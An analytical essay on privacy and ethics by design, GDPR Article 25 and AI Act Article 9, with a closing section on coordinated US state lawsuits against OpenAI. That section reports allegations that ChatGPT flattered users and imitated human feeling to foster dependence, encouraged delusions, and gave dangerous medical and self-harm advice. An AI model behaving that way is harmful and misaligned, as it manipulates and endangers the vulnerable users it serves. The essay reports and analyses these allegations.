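Before engineers can build privacy into a system, somebody has to decide what privacy means. Pohle, in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, calls it an "essentially contested concept", meaning that even specialists dispute its definition. Some scholars equate privacy with secrecy, others with a person's control over information about them, and others with keeping information in the setting where the person shared it. A hospital that sends test results to a specialist without asking the patient respects privacy in the last sense but not in the other two. Pohle compares "privacy by design" with "democracy by design", a phrase that would give a builder little guidance unless someone specified which kind of democracy to build.

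Engineers and lawyers also use the same technical words differently. Engineers who anonymise statistics usually try to stop outside attackers, while data protection law also treats the organisation that holds the data as a possible attacker. Differential privacy protects people against correct identification, but the law also covers false identification, since it gives people a right to have mistakes about them corrected. A mathematical guarantee may therefore cover only part of what privacy means in law.

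Morley and colleagues answer the complaint that ethical principles are vague by comparing them to a constitution. Nobody expects a constitution to contain rules for medical appliances, because more specific laws can build on it. This is a fair defence of general principles, but a country has a parliament and courts to work out the details, while a company that builds ethics into its own product usually works them out itself. Pohle wants designers at least to state which meaning of a term they use, and lawyers and engineers to record which techniques satisfy which requirements. People would still disagree, but outsiders could see which side a designer had taken.

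### Uses and suppliers that designers do not control

A careful designer can't prevent every harmful use. Suppose a program advises caseworkers on benefit claims, and its designers expect the caseworkers to check each recommendation. If managers then allow only two minutes per claim, the advice in effect becomes the decision, although nobody has changed the program. Pohle similarly argues that a system is secure only against the particular attackers and attacks its designers had in mind.

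Designers can still anticipate a good deal. The current text of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires companies to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and the knowledge and training that users are likely to have. A company could predict the two-minute check by visiting a busy benefits office. But the duty covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce, which implies that designers cannot address every risk.

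It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. A hospital might buy a chatbot from a start-up that uses another company's model, trained on text from millions of websites. If the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, each company can blame another. *If it ain't broke, don't fix it*, by Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues, collects proposals for improving the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. In one, Pierre Dewitte points out that the GDPR's duty to design for data protection binds only the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. But many controllers depend on components they can't redesign, as the telemedicine start-up TM does with its video service, and small ones have little power to demand better terms.

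The law can give duties to whoever controls the relevant part of the design, and the EU has begun to do this. Since August 2025, makers of internet-connected radio equipment that can process personal data have had to build in privacy safeguards. The AI Act also places its main design duties on the provider that develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name. Dewitte warns that treating every contributor as a joint controller, though simpler, could spread responsibility so thinly that people end up with less protection.

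### Technical answers to political questions

Morley and colleagues repeat the complaint that some ethics tools offer technical fixes for harms with social causes. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows why this matters. *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026) recounts how the tax authority looked for possible fraud with a program that treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of risk. The authority wrongly reclaimed benefits, which put tens of thousands of families in serious financial difficulty. Some had their children taken away. The government resigned in January 2021.

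Engineers could have removed nationality from the program, but they could not have settled how much evidence an official should need before demanding money back, or how harshly the state should treat a family it only suspects. A fairer program might even have made the state's policies on those questions look more respectable.

Ratti thinks critics sometimes judge one kind of AI ethics by the aims of another. An engineer who corrects a program's bias need not claim to have decided whether the state should use the program, because that question is for people who compare the program's purpose with society's principles. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody asks that question and has the power to act on the answer. Dainow and Brey tell a team to rethink an unethical purpose before it starts designing, but engineers at a tax authority are unlikely to be able to overrule the minister.

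### Ethical language without the substance

Companies can also adopt the vocabulary of ethics without changing their products. Critics call this "ethics washing", and Morley and colleagues suggest that some influential companies have used it to delay legislation. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) describes many organisations' past privacy efforts as "window dressing", in which they wrote long privacy policies but changed their practices little.

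Misuse of a phrase does not show that the method behind it is wrong. A company that follows Spiekermann and Winkler's procedure produces a register linking values to requirements. If the company gave an auditor access, the auditor could compare the register with the product, which would make empty claims easier to expose. A voluntary method does not require the company to give that access, and this is the main reason some critics turn to the law.

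### When one "by design" principle contradicts another

Lawmakers have adopted so many "by design" principles that some of them now conflict. *“By design” principles considered harmful* (Ruohonen, 2025), an essay in *Internet Policy Review*, gives the example of openness and security. Under "secure by default", a firewall (a program that controls traffic into a network) blocks everything except what is necessary. "Open by design" encourages public bodies to share their data, but complete openness would mean having no firewalls or access controls.

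Ruohonen's practical example is more convincing, since nobody proposes complete openness. Finland followed the open principle and published geographical data that reportedly turned out to include sensitive details about critical infrastructure. An authority can publish only part of such a collection, but it can't both publish and withhold the same record.

Two European laws on connected products also conflict. One allows products to process only the data they need, while the other promotes people's access to the data their products generate. If a heating system stores almost nothing, its owner has little to check when the bill seems too high. Veale and colleagues found a similar conflict in how Apple and Transport for London handled requests for personal data.

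Ruohonen suggests that lawmakers test proportionality before putting such a principle into law. For openness and security, they would imagine a fully open system and a fully closed one. If neither is acceptable, they would look for a balance and write the necessary exemptions or clarifications into the law. In the Finnish case, this might have meant publishing information about roads and lakes but leaving out power stations and water pipes. The test would reveal a conflict early, but it would not determine the right balance.

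### What European law asks of designers

The GDPR made data protection by design a legal duty in May 2018. *Article 25 Data protection by design and by default* requires controllers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" both when they plan to process data and while they do so. When choosing these measures, they must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the purpose of the processing and the risks to people.

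*Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), issued by the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, treat cost as a factor in deciding how to protect data, "rather than a ground to not implement" protection. A controller doesn't have to spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective. But it must not process data in violation of the law's principles, whatever compliance costs.

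On this reading, the law has the form of a constraint. If *c*(*m*) is the cost of a set of measures *m*, *p*(*m*) is the protection it gives and *p*₀ is the level the law requires, the controller may choose:

the *m* with the lowest *c*(*m*), provided that *p*(*m*) ≥ *p*₀

If a €5,000 system and a €50,000 system would both protect a clinic's records adequately, the clinic may buy the cheaper one. If only the €50,000 system were adequate and the clinic could not afford it, the clinic would have to change its plans for the data. The formula makes the rule look more exact than it is, because the law does not put a number on *p*₀.

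Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and credit decisions. The provider must first remove or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". It must then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains must be "acceptable". Putting design first reflects the same preference for prevention as García-Cuesta's first principle.

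Article 9 does not mention cost, and lawyers disagree about whether a provider may weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefit. Its requirement to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" sounds strict, but its term "acceptable" leaves room for judgement. The provider must also find an "appropriate balance" in meeting the Act's requirements.

The difference affects the choice between the invented programs that sort patients' messages. Design C injured one patient per 10,000 messages and was 86% accurate, while design E injured two and was 90.5% accurate. If Article 9 applied, a provider that read "as far as technically feasible" on its own would have to choose C. If the provider read the phrase in the context of the whole article, it might defend E by arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable. Under full functionality, the provider's engineers would try to invent a design as safe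 as C and as accurate as E, but they would still need a rule for deciding what to sell in the meantime.

| | GDPR Article 25 | AI Act Article 9 | Full functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Any designer |
| Aim | Effective protection of personal data and people's rights | Lower risk through design, with an acceptable risk remaining | Ethical requirements together with every other legitimate objective |
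| Role of cost | Helps decide between effective measures | No mention | No rule |
| If protection makes the system less useful | The required protection comes first | The provider reduces the risk and judges whether the rest is acceptable | The designer looks for a way to avoid the loss |

Neither law guarantees that a system will keep all its functions. Both let companies look for a design that keeps them, and a company that finds one can comply at lower cost. Article 9 also requires providers to test a system against measures and thresholds they have defined in advance, which resembles Cavoukian's advice to agree on objectives beforehand.

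Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Until the duties apply, people affected by a high-risk system can often rely on the GDPR, but they can't demand that its provider follow Article 9 of the AI Act.

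### A duty without much guidance

Article 25 gives engineers few instructions. It names only one security technique, pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. Rubinstein and Good (2020) argue in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)* that companies could satisfy the article with "business as usual" or with very innovative designs.

Rubinstein had presented an earlier version of the argument in Brussels. *The Trouble with Article 25 (and How to Fix It)* (Calvi, 2019) summarizes the event and describes a comparison of two firms that sell targeted advertising. One kept its old business model and relied on policies, such as notices and settings for users. The other redesigned its system to collect less personal data. The second approach protects people even if they don't trust the firm, but Article 25 does not make clear whether the first is good enough.

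The GDPR is based on two conflicting assumptions about companies. Its rules on consent and transparency rely on a company to behave properly once users have made an informed choice, whereas its rule on collecting as little data as possible guards against the chance that it won't. An engineer following the first assumption builds a better settings page, while one following the second uses cryptography to keep the company from getting the data.

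Vague wording can help a law stay relevant as technology changes. The EDPB reads Article 25 as requiring effective protection without prescribing a particular technique, because a measure that works today may be inadequate in a few years. A law that named the best encryption of 2016 might by now require something obsolete. The EDPB also suggests ways for companies to show results, such as fewer complaints or faster replies to people who ask for their data. But companies may choose their own metrics, so they can pick ones that make their protection look better than it is.

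Rubinstein proposed that regulators keep catalogues of the best available techniques and adjust penalties to favour companies that use them. A catalogue is easier to update than a law, so it would probably help engineers more without tying them to outdated technology. Something like this still seems necessary, because Ro finds in *focus areas when implementing data protection by design and by default* that companies apply this duty inconsistently nearly a decade after the EU adopted the GDPR.

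### Legal protection by design

Moraes thinks ethics by design has a deeper problem than vague instructions, because nobody can force a company to follow it. Ethics also cannot end a dispute when two theories give different answers, and it provides no agreed procedure for weighing values such as privacy and transparency. Courts and regulators can issue binding decisions, and they have legal procedures for reaching them.

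Moraes instead defends legal protection by design, an idea from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt. Developers build a system so that people can exercise their legal rights against it. This differs from turning the law into code that enforces itself. If a benefits program automatically applied a built-in reading of the law, with no way to challenge it, the software would in effect replace the judge. Legal protection by design keeps the evidence and human involvement that a judge or regulator would need.

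Moraes compares the two approaches using an imaginary program that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits. Under ethics by design, the developers choose data carefully, test for discrimination and make the results understandable to caseworkers. If speed conflicts with fairness, the authority settles the matter internally, and a rejected applicant can do little except complain.

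Under legal protection by design, the authority or the provider would have to:

- assess the program's effect on fundamental rights and check that it meets the legal requirements before anyone uses it
- keep logs that show how the system reached a result
- give a person real power to oversee the system
- let applicants obtain an explanation and complain to a regulator, as Articles 86 and 85 of the AI Act allow

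Without the logs, an applicant may have no way to prove that the program made a mistake, although they do not show who is right. The logs have to exist before the dispute starts, so this remedy depends on early design.

Moraes is right that a rule without enforcement gives people weak protection, but slightly overstates the difference between ethics and law. Judges also disagree about values. When they apply the proportionality test, they ask whether a limit on a right serves a legitimate aim, whether it is necessary and whether its benefits justify it. The last question calls for much the same moral judgement that ethicists make. Moraes also insists that fundamental rights cannot be traded off, although the test exists to decide when a state may limit them. The law mainly adds an institution that people can appeal to, with the authority to decide and a duty to give reasons.

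Enforceable rules can also produce poor designs. Moraes's example of legal protection by design is the cookie banner, which asks website visitors to consent to tracking. These banners implement a legal requirement in software, but many steer people into accepting more than they realise. Regulators can punish the worst of them, but designers who understood the purpose of consent would not have built them. Moraes therefore keeps ethics by design in a supporting role, to help developers notice the values at stake.

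### Repairing what prevention misses

Even a very good system will make mistakes if enough people use it. Suppose a benefits program handles two million claims a year and gets 0.5% of them, or 10,000, wrong. If better design halves the error rate, 5,000 people still need somebody to correct the decision.

One of these people may notice a fault that testing missed. Article 9 requires providers to analyse what they learn from monitoring a system after release and to update their assessment of its risks. A report about one patient's injury can therefore prevent another's. For this to work, an engineer needs to receive the report, and the system's records need to show which version of the model gave the answer.

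The Dutch families needed a corrected program, but they also needed officials to find the wrong decisions, cancel the debts and repay the money they had taken. Individual appeals work only for people who know something has gone wrong and have time to pursue it, so an authority that discovers a systematic error should look for the other victims itself.

An appeal also needs a reviewer who can change the result. European law already gives people some rights to human review of automated decisions, but going to court is expensive, and a reviewer who always defers to the computer offers little protection. One proposal that Kloza and colleagues collected would require review by a person "with the necessary competence and authority to understand and alter the decision", and the decision would have no effect until the review was complete.

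That delay would help a family living on benefits, because winning an appeal after six months does not undo an eviction. It would also mean that some people kept receiving money they had no right to. Engineers can make reviews quicker by giving the reviewer clear records, but only lawmakers can decide who should bear the loss until a review is finished.

Compensation is for losses that a new decision can't reverse. The EDPS asked EU lawmakers in 2018 for "appropriate liability rules" in the laws that influence how companies design technology. A company has a stronger financial reason to accept some loss of functionality when it must pay for the harm its design causes than when it can make its users pay.

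### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting its products as safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and of using flattery and imitation of human feeling to make users dependent. Iowa added a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

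Several of these accusations concern design choices, such as how agreeable to make a chatbot and how to check a user's age. The states also cite OpenAI's safety promises, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The law can therefore be used against ethics washing. A promise made for public relations can become evidence of deception if a company tells customers that its product is safe and a court finds that it knew otherwise.

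OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards. The company also said it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, also reports the company's statement that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. We can learn little from that average about the few who spend hours on it, who may be most at risk.

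The states still have to prove their case. Proving it would not show that prevention is impossible, because they argue that OpenAI knew of dangers and failed to deal with them. OpenAI's request for common rules has some merit, because a company that is alone in adding costly safeguards may lose customers to competitors. But a general rule for the future would not resolve the claim that particular people have already been hurt.

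The finality that Moraes expects from law could be slow to arrive, because lawsuits can take years and their outcomes may differ. Florida had already brought similar claims in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same questions in parallel, and a design that satisfies a judge in Iowa might not satisfy one in Arizona.

Settlements can, however, change products as well as pay for past harm. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety. The settlement included a promise of stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. The agreement did not bind those competitors, and it came too late for anyone the old design had already harmed, but children who join the two networks from now on should be better protected.
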